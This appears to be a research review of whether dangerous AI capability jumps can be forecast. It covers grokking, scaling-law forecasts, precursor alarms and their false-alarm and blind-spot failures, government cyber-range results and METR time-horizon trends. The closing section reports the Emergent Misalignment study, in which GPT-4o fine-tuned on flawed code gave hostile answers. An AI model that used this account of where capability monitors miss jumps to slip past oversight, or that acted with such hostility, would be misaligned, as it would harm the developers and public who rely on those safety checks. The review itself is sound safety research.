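Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters that saw nearly all its training text only once. They grouped training examples by when their loss flattened, and matched each group with similar benchmark questions. Scores on the questions rose well after the loss on the matching examples had flattened, and at different times for different groups. They call this "local grokking".

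OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through only some of its components. Li and colleagues found that after the loss had settled, related examples took increasingly similar routes through the model. In all four subject areas tested, two measures of these routes had correlations with benchmark accuracy of at least 0.92 in absolute value. The correlations for training loss ranged from about zero to 0.8, even though loss should fall as accuracy rises. An operator could calculate the route measures without any test questions. But the correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy had begun to climb, so they show that the measures track an improvement already under way but not that they give early warning of one.

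In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) doubt that the results from Li and colleagues demonstrate grokking. Li's team fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the delay may not come from the original training alone. They also used training loss to identify memorised examples, with no held-out examples for comparison.

Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text. They tested whether the models preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. For five kinds of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy earlier on sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text than on the others. Random divisions of the same sentences rarely produced such a large lag. The researchers had selected kinds of grammar on which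 they could measure an improvement, and they dropped a sixth kind that showed no lag. The experiment is good evidence that rules can generalise late in ordinary training, but the models were tiny and it does not show how common this is.

Studies that don't involve grokking also provide evidence of hidden progress in language models. Barez and colleagues cite one in which a model's attention began to follow sentence structure before its score on a grammar test improved, and another in which circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was not improving. They caution that no study has shown that the numerical findings from grokking experiments hold for large-scale training.

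The chance of a late jump in the coding agent depends largely on how the company fine-tunes it. A single pass through each week's new work is quite unlike the conditions that produce a long delay, but many passes through a small, fixed set of security examples would be much closer. The company could keep some of those examples out of training and compare the agent's scores on the two groups. If the agent did almost perfectly on the examples it trained on and poorly on the rest, a late jump would be possible, but the company could not tell from the gap whether one was coming.

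## Can a jump be forecast before it happens?

Finding a smooth curve behind a jump afterwards is easier than forecasting the jump. Forecasters have to name the skill and say when, or at what size, a system will acquire it, before anyone has seen the system do it. Many researchers settle for a backtest, in which they set aside the results of their largest models, forecast them from the smaller models, and compare the forecasts with the actual results. Backtests are more convincing than fitting a curve afterwards, but they usually cover tasks where a jump is already known to have occurred, and researchers can keep adjusting the method until it fits.

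### Forecasts from smaller models

The best-known true forecast concerned GPT-4. Before the model finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using the formula

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

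Here the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. Suppose that k is 0.2 and that a model with a thousandth of the compute solves one problem in 1% of attempts. The formula then gives about 5% at a hundredth of the compute, 16% at a tenth and 31% for the full model. (These numbers are invented.)

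OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. But the formula works only if the smaller models sometimes succeed, because nobody can fit this curve to pass rates of zero. OpenAI also acknowledged that some capabilities remain hard to predict. On one test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

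In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured pass rates so low that an ordinary test would record them as zero. They sampled answers to each question until one passed, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts, and divided the number of passes by the number of attempts. One pass in 20,000 attempts gives an estimate of 0.005%.

The researchers trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters on two mixtures of data, then used the smaller models' scores to forecast the largest model's. One method extrapolated from the models' average scores. The other fitted a separate curve to each question, also using the loss on the correct answer where successes were too rare to fit a curve on their own.

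| Test | Actual score | Forecast from averages | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first data mixture | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second data mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Guessing films from emojis | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best forecast was off by only 0.05% of the actual score, but on the film test the same method's forecast was 19% too high and less accurate than the simpler method's. The forecasts also did not extrapolate far. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and roughly 2.6 times the compute, because the amount of training text grew with model size.

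Hu and colleagues then tried eight tasks in which models had to pick up unusual patterns from a few examples. On five of them, success rates rose faster with model size than the formula allows, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have given forecasts that were too low. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded within the limit, which left too few data points to tell.

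Hu and colleagues suggest that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that one which improves faster eventually overtakes the others. Suppose that over four model sizes, one mechanism succeeds in 0.03%, 0.09%, 0.22% and 0.47% of attempts, as the formula would predict. A second mechanism also follows the formula, but with a steeper curve. It almost never succeeds at the first two sizes, then succeeds in 0.17% of attempts at the third and 7.7% at the fourth. If the model always uses the better mechanism, its first three scores all come from the slower one. Those scores point to about 0.5% at the fourth size, but the model actually reaches 7.7%. Even perfect measurements of the first three models would not have revealed the coming jump. Hu and colleagues showed that this idea fits their curves, but did not look for the mechanisms inside the networks.

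Chains of steps have the opposite effect. Hu and colleagues prove that if success on each step follows the formula, success on the whole chain grows more slowly than the formula allows, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. A jump that comes from multiplying the success rates of many steps, as in the mirage argument, should therefore be easier to anticipate than one that comes from a new mechanism.

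### When every smaller model fails

Fine-tuning can reveal an ability in models that are too weak to show it otherwise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to estimate when models would acquire an ability without fine-tuning. They took saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, almost all of which did no better than chance when prompted with a few examples. They fine-tuned the copies on different amounts of data for the task, and estimated the pretraining loss at which scores began to rise for each amount. With more fine-tuning data, the rise began in weaker copies. They described this shift with the curve

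E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. Extending the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast.

In backtests against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, all four forecasts came within 0.1 nats of the true loss. Snell and colleagues then withheld the stronger copies to test how early the method would work. It could forecast the rise from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on grade-school maths, 2.3 times less on judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times less on common-sense questions. On the maths problems, however, one forecast failed even though another from models with less compute had succeeded. Even the largest gap in compute, 4.3 times, is barely more than the fourfold increase between tests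 under Anthropic's old rule.

Snell and colleagues note that this falls far short of the thousandfold distance in the GPT-4 forecast. But OpenAI forecast further improvement on problems that smaller models could already solve occasionally, while Snell and colleagues forecast the first improvement above chance. They also made one forecast without knowing the outcome. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on.

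They warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. To forecast an attack skill this way, a company would also have to collect examples of attacks and train copies of its agent on them.

A newer approach requires no fine-tuning and no successful attempts. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models an expert's solution to read and measured how well the models predicted each token. A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps once it has seen the steps before them. One measure was how often the expert's token was among the model's five most likely choices. The average across tokens could give more weight to rare tokens or to points where the model was uncertain.

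For models partway through training, these measures forecast later accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods. They also ranked 18 finished models on hard reasoning tests much better than loss on general text did, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 against 0.36 (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship). The measures require solutions written by people or stronger models, so they can't be used for an attack that nobody has yet devised.

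Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, backtested forecasts of pass rates on grade-school maths, using either compute or a similar measure, the probability a model assigns to a reference solution. Forecasts from compute were reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The fit based on solution probability was much more stable. Its constants barely changed even when it used only models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall. Using this method on a model that hasn't been trained yet also requires forecasting the probability it will assign to the solution. The company with the coding agent could measure that probability directly, since its agent already exists.

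### How often do the trends hold?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task scores to pretraining loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, varied erratically, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

The trend could also depend on details of the test. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and highlighted three whose trends differed. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, which used a different number of answer options. Some apparent failures may have simple causes. One test showed no trend when the models covered a narrow range of loss, but did over a wider range. The 39% figure therefore describes how often a simple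 curve fitted under the usual methods, and better methods might raise it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* observes that scores often follow simple curves in controlled experiments, but that noisy metrics and differences in how developers train their models often disrupt those curves in practice.

Better methods do make loss easier to forecast. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual smooth relationship between loss and scale holds even for models with only 4 million parameters, if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly enough. Testing 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size was not enough to recover the relationship, but testing 256 gave an accurate curve. However, curves fitted to separate samples of runs agreed closely at the sizes tested but diverged when extended far beyond those sizes.

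Their results also imply that loss is a less reliable measure of capability in a system that keeps learning. Models with the same loss tend to have the same capabilities only if they trained on the same data. The coding agent trains on new work every week, so two versions with equal loss on general text could differ in how well they attack software.

### Rare behaviour in an existing model

A behaviour can also seem to appear suddenly because testers ran too few queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small set of queries to estimate what a model would do when it received many more. They measured each query's probability of producing a given harmful output, and looked at how the highest probabilities grew with the number of queries. If p is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, the method assumes that −log(p) falls by a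 constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The negative natural logarithms of these chances are 9.2 and 6.9, so the value falls by a quarter. If it falls by a quarter twice more, it reaches 5.2 and then 3.9, which correspond to chances of about 0.6% for one query in 10,000 and 2% for one in 100,000.

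Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability, among 90,000 queries, of eliciting dangerous chemical or biological information. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for such misuse, 34% of forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

The forecast assumes the same model and the same kind of queries, so it cannot predict a capability the model has not yet learned. It could still help the company with the coding agent between updates. If the agent fails at all of 100 attacks, the company could measure how likely each was to succeed and estimate the risk over 10,000 attacks. It would have to repeat the measurements after the next round of fine-tuning. Jones and colleagues suggest using the highest probability for live monitoring, where fresh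 queries would also make the forecast less sensitive to changes in how people use the model.

### Forecasts within one training run

Baherwani and colleagues found that the timing of jumps varies widely even between models of the same size. An operator therefore cannot use model size to predict when a jump will happen in a particular run, and needs a signal from the run itself.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested such signals as forecasts and scored each on lead time and false-alarm rate. Lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the arrival of the skill. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs in which the alarm goes off but the skill never arrives. Both measures are necessary because an alarm that fires at every check would score well on lead time alone, and one that never fires would score well on false alarms alone.

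In the main experiment, Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on an artificial language that often repeated earlier sequences. The skill was copying a repeated sequence, which relies on induction heads. Howe counted it as present once repetition improved a network's predictions by at least 2 nats on two checks in a row. The precursor was the previous-token head that induction heads depend on, and the alarm fired when that head's score passed a fixed level.

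The networks acquired the skill between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run, and its alarms fired in nearly the same order as the networks acquired the skill, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on training loss, with a threshold Howe chose in hindsight to give it the best possible chance, had the same correlation. But its median warning was only 50 steps, and at worst it fired 25 steps after the skill appeared. The loss rule ranked the runs so well because it was detecting the jump as it happened.

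In these networks, the useful warning of a jump came from the internal mechanism. The small early improvements in copying were almost uncorrelated with the jump's timing (−0.03).

Howe used half the runs to turn the alarm into a forecast with a window about 300 steps wide. The skill arrived within the window in all 15 remaining runs. Howe then froze the rule and tested it on 20 networks trained afterwards. The forecast was right for all ten networks that were wider and trained with less repetition. It was also right for nine of the ten that learned a different artificial language.

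Further experiments showed that the fixed delay of 975 steps worked only because those changes had barely affected the speed of learning. Halving the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) made the delay between the alarm and the skill 2.3 times as long, and halving the number of examples per step had almost the same effect. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm typically came after about 84% of the steps needed to acquire the skill. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a proportion, forecasting that the skill would arrive at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, or between steps 5,550 and 6,800 for an alarm at step 5,000. The new rule was right in all five runs of another blind test, which used a learning rate Howe had not used before.

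The proportion is measured from the start of training, so it is awkward to apply to a system that keeps learning. If the coding agent's precursor appears after 30 weekly updates, it is unclear whether to count from the original training, the first update or the first week the agent's work involved the relevant skill.

Larger public models offer partial support. Howe examined checkpoints from three model families, with up to about a billion parameters, and the precursor appeared before copying in all three. In one, OLMo-2, the precursor was present after a billion tokens of training, and copying first appeared at the next checkpoint examined, after 21 billion. This order matches the small networks, but the checkpoints are too few and too far apart to test whether anyone could have forecast the timing.

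### Runs in which the skill could not form

Howe measured false alarms on runs that would never acquire the skill. In the main experiment, ten networks trained on a language without repetition, where copying does not help, and five had only one layer, so they could not form induction heads. None of these 15 runs set off the alarm, and neither did any of the six blocked runs in the first two blind tests.

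This was an easy test, because the precursor never formed in the language without repetition. Howe therefore designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful even without anything to copy. The precursor formed in all ten blocked runs, producing a false alarm in each.

Howe had also specified in advance a stricter rule that required both the precursor and early signs of copying at the same check. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that did acquire the skill, it gave a median warning of 1,900 steps and ranked them perfectly. Early signs of copying would not have been enough alone, since they gave false alarms in two cases out of ten.

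A similar problem could easily arise with the coding agent. An internal mechanism for tracing how data moves through a program would help the agent both exploit flaws and fix them, so an alarm based on that mechanism might fire when the agent had only become better at fixing them.

The correctly combined rule gave no false alarms in any of Howe's 33 blocked runs. With that many runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. Even a low rate adds up when a company watches for many skills. If it had 20 independent alarms, each with a 5% chance of going off falsely in a training run, the chance of at least one false alarm per run would be 64%.

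### Changes to the training recipe

Howe also studied 466 grokking runs, some on modular arithmetic and some on images of handwritten digits. For the digits, a monitor that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before the network generalised, while keeping false alarms within 5%.

The combined monitor gave little or no warning when Howe tuned it on ordinary runs and then applied it to runs with altered training, such as those that held the overall size of the weights constant. A monitor based only on weight size did no better, with a median warning of zero. The altered training disrupted the same signals that had helped the combined monitor avoid false alarms. A developer could therefore test a monitor carefully on their usual training recipe, find very few false alarms, and still lose the warning when the recipe changed.

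A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning under the altered training. But it was prone to false alarms in networks that seemed to be making progress but never generalised. Howe got the best compromise by combining this probe with a range of weight sizes in which earlier studies had found generalisation could occur. The combination kept 12,400 steps of warning because that range came from knowledge of the mechanism rather than tuning on the ordinary runs.

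Other attempts failed outright. On the arithmetic tasks, no forecaster could stay within the 5% limit, because some networks that never generalised showed stronger signs of progress than those that later did. Another probe at first gave 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on new runs. It was mostly detecting Howe's changes to the training.

### What is missing for dangerous capabilities

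Howe's forecasts cover one skill with a known mechanism, in networks small enough to train by the dozen on a single graphics card. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody knows of a precursor, and finding one would probably require a model that already has the capability.

Even if the company with the coding agent had a precursor to watch, it would need to know how long after the alarm the capability tends to arrive. Howe could measure that delay across 30 networks that acquired the skill, but a developer usually trains a frontier model once. The company could use smaller models instead only if they could also acquire the capability, so it would have to create dangerous systems deliberately to calibrate the alarm.

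It would also need runs in which the capability could not form, including some in which the precursor was useful for something else. Howe considers a library of such runs the most practical next step for large developers. They could in principle create these runs by removing the training examples that a capability depends on. To prevent copying, Howe only had to remove repetition. But an agent may learn to attack software from ordinary bug fixes, and removing all of those would leave it unable to do its job.

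Any change that affected the speed of learning would require rechecking the alarm. A company that fine-tunes its agent on a different mix of work each week might have to recheck it constantly. An alarm that tracks how circuits form during training would also miss improvements that come from the agent saving better notes. Measuring how well the agent predicts expert solutions, as Patel and colleagues did, could still detect those improvements if the agent could use its notes during the test.

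## Have dangerous capabilities jumped in real systems, including ones that learn after release?

Evidence on real systems is much coarser than Howe's. Outsiders usually test each frontier model once, around its release, so the public record is a few dozen results, weeks or months apart, from models that differ in size, data and training method. These results can show that a new model did better than the earlier trend would suggest, but not how abruptly the model gained the ability during training. An operator with a drift-based trigger mainly needs to know whether the new model departed from the trend.

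### Attacks on computer systems

The series closest to the coding agent's case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained target. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. A model's time horizon here is the length of task it can complete with 80% probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

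In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI could not tell how far above, because its tests had become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt.

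Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. By a rough calculation, if horizons had doubled every 4.7 months from that model's level, the best model six months later would have managed tasks of about 40 minutes. Eight hours is three and a half doublings more. The true excess could be much smaller, because the starting point is a single model that may have been below the trend line, and six tasks is a very small sample. But an operator who used the evidence available in February to set a margin of two doublings could easily have found it too small.

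AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The earlier trend did not depend on one odd result, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The task lengths are a weaker point, because AISI based most of them on experts' estimates instead of timing people.

AISI also runs "cyber ranges", which simulate attacks on whole networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 14 hours. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an unsigned summary of AISI's results, reports that the best model's average rose from under 2 steps to 9.8 in the 18 months to February 2026, when the best model was Claude Opus 4.6. With more time, Opus 4.6 averaged 15.6 steps and completed 22 in its best run.

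No model had finished the range by then. Mythos Preview finished it in April, and a newer version later did so in 6 of 10 attempts. The share of attempts that completed the attack rose from zero to more than half within months, whereas the average number of steps completed had been climbing for a year and a half. This is the pattern from the mirage argument, in a task that resembles a real attack. Someone watching the average would have known that models were getting further, but not that one release would complete all the remaining steps.

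The newer version of Mythos Preview also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases". This is more worrying for a trigger than a strong new model, because a developer may treat a later version of the same model as a minor update. The sample is small, though. An agent with a steady 15% success rate would fail all ten attempts about 20% of the time, and would succeed in three or more about as often.

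The sharpest contrast between models so far comes from a harder range, which has stronger security controls and no route planted by AISI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The models had their cyber safeguards switched off. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and that the speed of progress surprised AISI. A pass-or-fail result does not show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding, so the underlying gain may have been less abrupt than the results suggest.

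Other measurements also show that progress has sped up. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study that used ten professional security experts and a 50% success rate. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed, on average, half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. These coarser averages would look the same whether the skill had grown steadily or arrived in a single release.

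### Longer software tasks

METR measures time horizons on general software work, at a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives new estimates for 14 models, based on 228 tasks. The table shows four of these estimates and the Opus 4.6 figure from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post about forecasts of AI progress. The last column shows the gain expected if horizons double every 131 days, METR's estimate for models since 2023.

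| Model | Released | Time horizon | Gain over the row above | Gain expected from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 60 minutes | – | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |

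Two models beat the trend, one matched it and one fell below it. With a safety margin of one doubling, o3 and Opus 4.6 would count as jumps, though o3 only barely, and none of the four would with a margin of two doublings.

Even the larger of these gains is uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about 3 to 12 hours, so it includes the estimate for Opus 4.6. Part of the apparent leap could come from underestimating the older model. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

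Whether a model is "above the trend" also depends on how the trend is measured. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. With the new tasks and a 2024 start, it was 89 days, and the expected gain for Opus 4.6 rises to 1.8 times, not far below the actual gain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* shows how this ambiguity affects forecasts. It revisits its author's prediction, made before Opus 4.6 appeared, that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15. In the first weeks of the year, Opus 4.6 reached half the central forecast of 24 hours, which was about a third of the way there from Opus 4.5.

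The same multiple of the horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly changes for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long, then rises steadily. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with a much smaller improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A trigger based on the horizon in hours could register a jump in the first range when ability had changed little, while a trigger based on underlying ability could miss that jump.

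ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The uncertainty in the horizons is the bigger problem for a company with a capability threshold, because a nominal threshold of eight hours could correspond to anything from three and a half hours to eighteen.

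There is also a dispute about whether the benchmark trends carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. A jump on a benchmark may therefore mean a smaller jump in real work. This is less reassuring about cyberattacks than about research, because an attacker can automatically check whether an attack worked and try again, while much research has no such test.

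The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. AISI has to limit its cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens per attempt because without a limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. A metric close to its maximum can hardly rise, however much a system improves, so a trigger based on it would fail to go off.

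### General capability indices

AI systems eventually score near the maximum on any single benchmark, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into an index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined this index and three other measures: METR's time horizons, a combined score on mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, then compared how well each curve, when fitted only to earlier results, predicted the next six months of results.

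On three of the four measures, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, followed a single line. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their new training methods at problems like WeirdML's, in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. However, Epoch also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data for comparison.

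This is the clearest case of a general jump among frontier models. It had several known causes that arrived within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer. The developers chose to make these changes, so they could have ordered a full assessment without waiting for any metric to move. However, Epoch's other accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well, and the split between the two kinds of model is not perfectly clean.

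A second acceleration is harder to explain. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own version of the index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI assistance with research had probably caused much of this, but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

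The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), proposes a simpler explanation, that each company sped up once and the industry-wide curve followed whichever was ahead. When the index is broken down by company, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration could be the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. The data are too sparse to settle this. Either way, Anthropic's own record in mid-2025 still showed steady progress at half the later rate, so it would have been unwise for the company to base its safety margin on that record.

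### A smooth metric changes its slope

OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss in November 2026. Its chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Pretraining loss changes smoothly, so a company might set a drift-based trigger on it.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the loss figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, which is 7.1 times as fast.

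A trigger that required a full assessment whenever this loss fell by 0.05 would have fired about every 27 months at the old rate and would fire about every 4 months at the new one. If a company had instead reassessed every six months, the loss would have fallen by 0.011 between assessments before the change and by 0.078 after it.

The sharp bend has several possible explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research paying off at once. On this account, the pace of discovery need not have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the early models divided text into tokens differently, and reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement.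 Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small.

The trend in capability indices did not change at the same point as the trend in OpenAI's perplexity. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on this discrepancy, covering Epoch's index and one of METR's own. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a better base model need not lead to a matching gain in the finished system. If a trigger based on loss had fired seven times as often in 2026, some of those alarms would have been early or unnecessary.

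The opposite error had already occurred. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If these are scores on Epoch's index, as the scale suggests, the gain was larger than the one from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to GPT-5, which score 130 and 150. On METR's new tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon was 5 minutes and o3's was 119. Part of that difference, but not all of it, falls in the range where Fithian found horizons easy to lengthen.

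An operator who watched only pretraining loss would have missed one of the largest capability gains on record. Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers measure this loss on the raw pretrained model, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Systems that keep learning after release change only in those later stages, or outside training altogether.

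### Reinforcement learning from almost no reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. If only complete success earns a reward and every attempt fails, training has nothing to strengthen. A model can therefore make almost no progress on a task for a long time, then improve quickly once it starts to succeed.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Yiyou Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated sudden jumps during training on DELTA, a benchmark made up of families of artificial programming problems, including some that the starting model failed to solve in a large number of attempts. The researchers first rewarded partial solutions to get the model started, and also tried methods such as replaying earlier successes and ordering problems by difficulty. On some families, the reward then stayed near zero for a long time before rising abruptly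 to almost perfect accuracy. The researchers call this grokking, although that term usually refers to a model generalizing long after it has fit its training data, and here the delay was in learning the task at all.

A simple model explains the shape. Let p be the chance of success, and let it depend on a single internal score z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose each update raises z in proportion to how much a small increase in z would raise p, which is p(1 − p). Then p grows at the rate

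rate of growth = constant × p² × (1 − p)²

When p is small, a tenfold increase in p makes it grow a hundred times as fast. If p takes 900 updates to rise from 0.1% to 1%, it takes only about 95 more to reach 10%, and 13 more to reach 50%. A probe with 100 tasks would show one success or none for most of that time, and then dozens. Real training is messier, since other things the model learns may help with the task, and many methods rescale the updates. But an operator who sampled tens of thousands of attempts, as Hu and colleagues did, could detect the slow growth before the rapid rise.

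Models trained on DELTA could apply what they learned to harder problems of the same kind and to new combinations of familiar skills, but they did poorly on problems that required a different kind of solution. If attack skills behave the same way, a coding agent that suddenly learned one technique might use it widely without gaining unrelated techniques at the same time.

Cursor's frequent updates rely on reinforcement learning from users' reactions. Such feedback probably rewards partial progress more than a pass-or-fail test does, so a long plateau is less likely. A company that rewarded its agent only for fixing a bug completely would come closer to the conditions in the experiment.

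### Sharp changes during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, such as one about its wishes for the future. The original GPT-4o did not do this.

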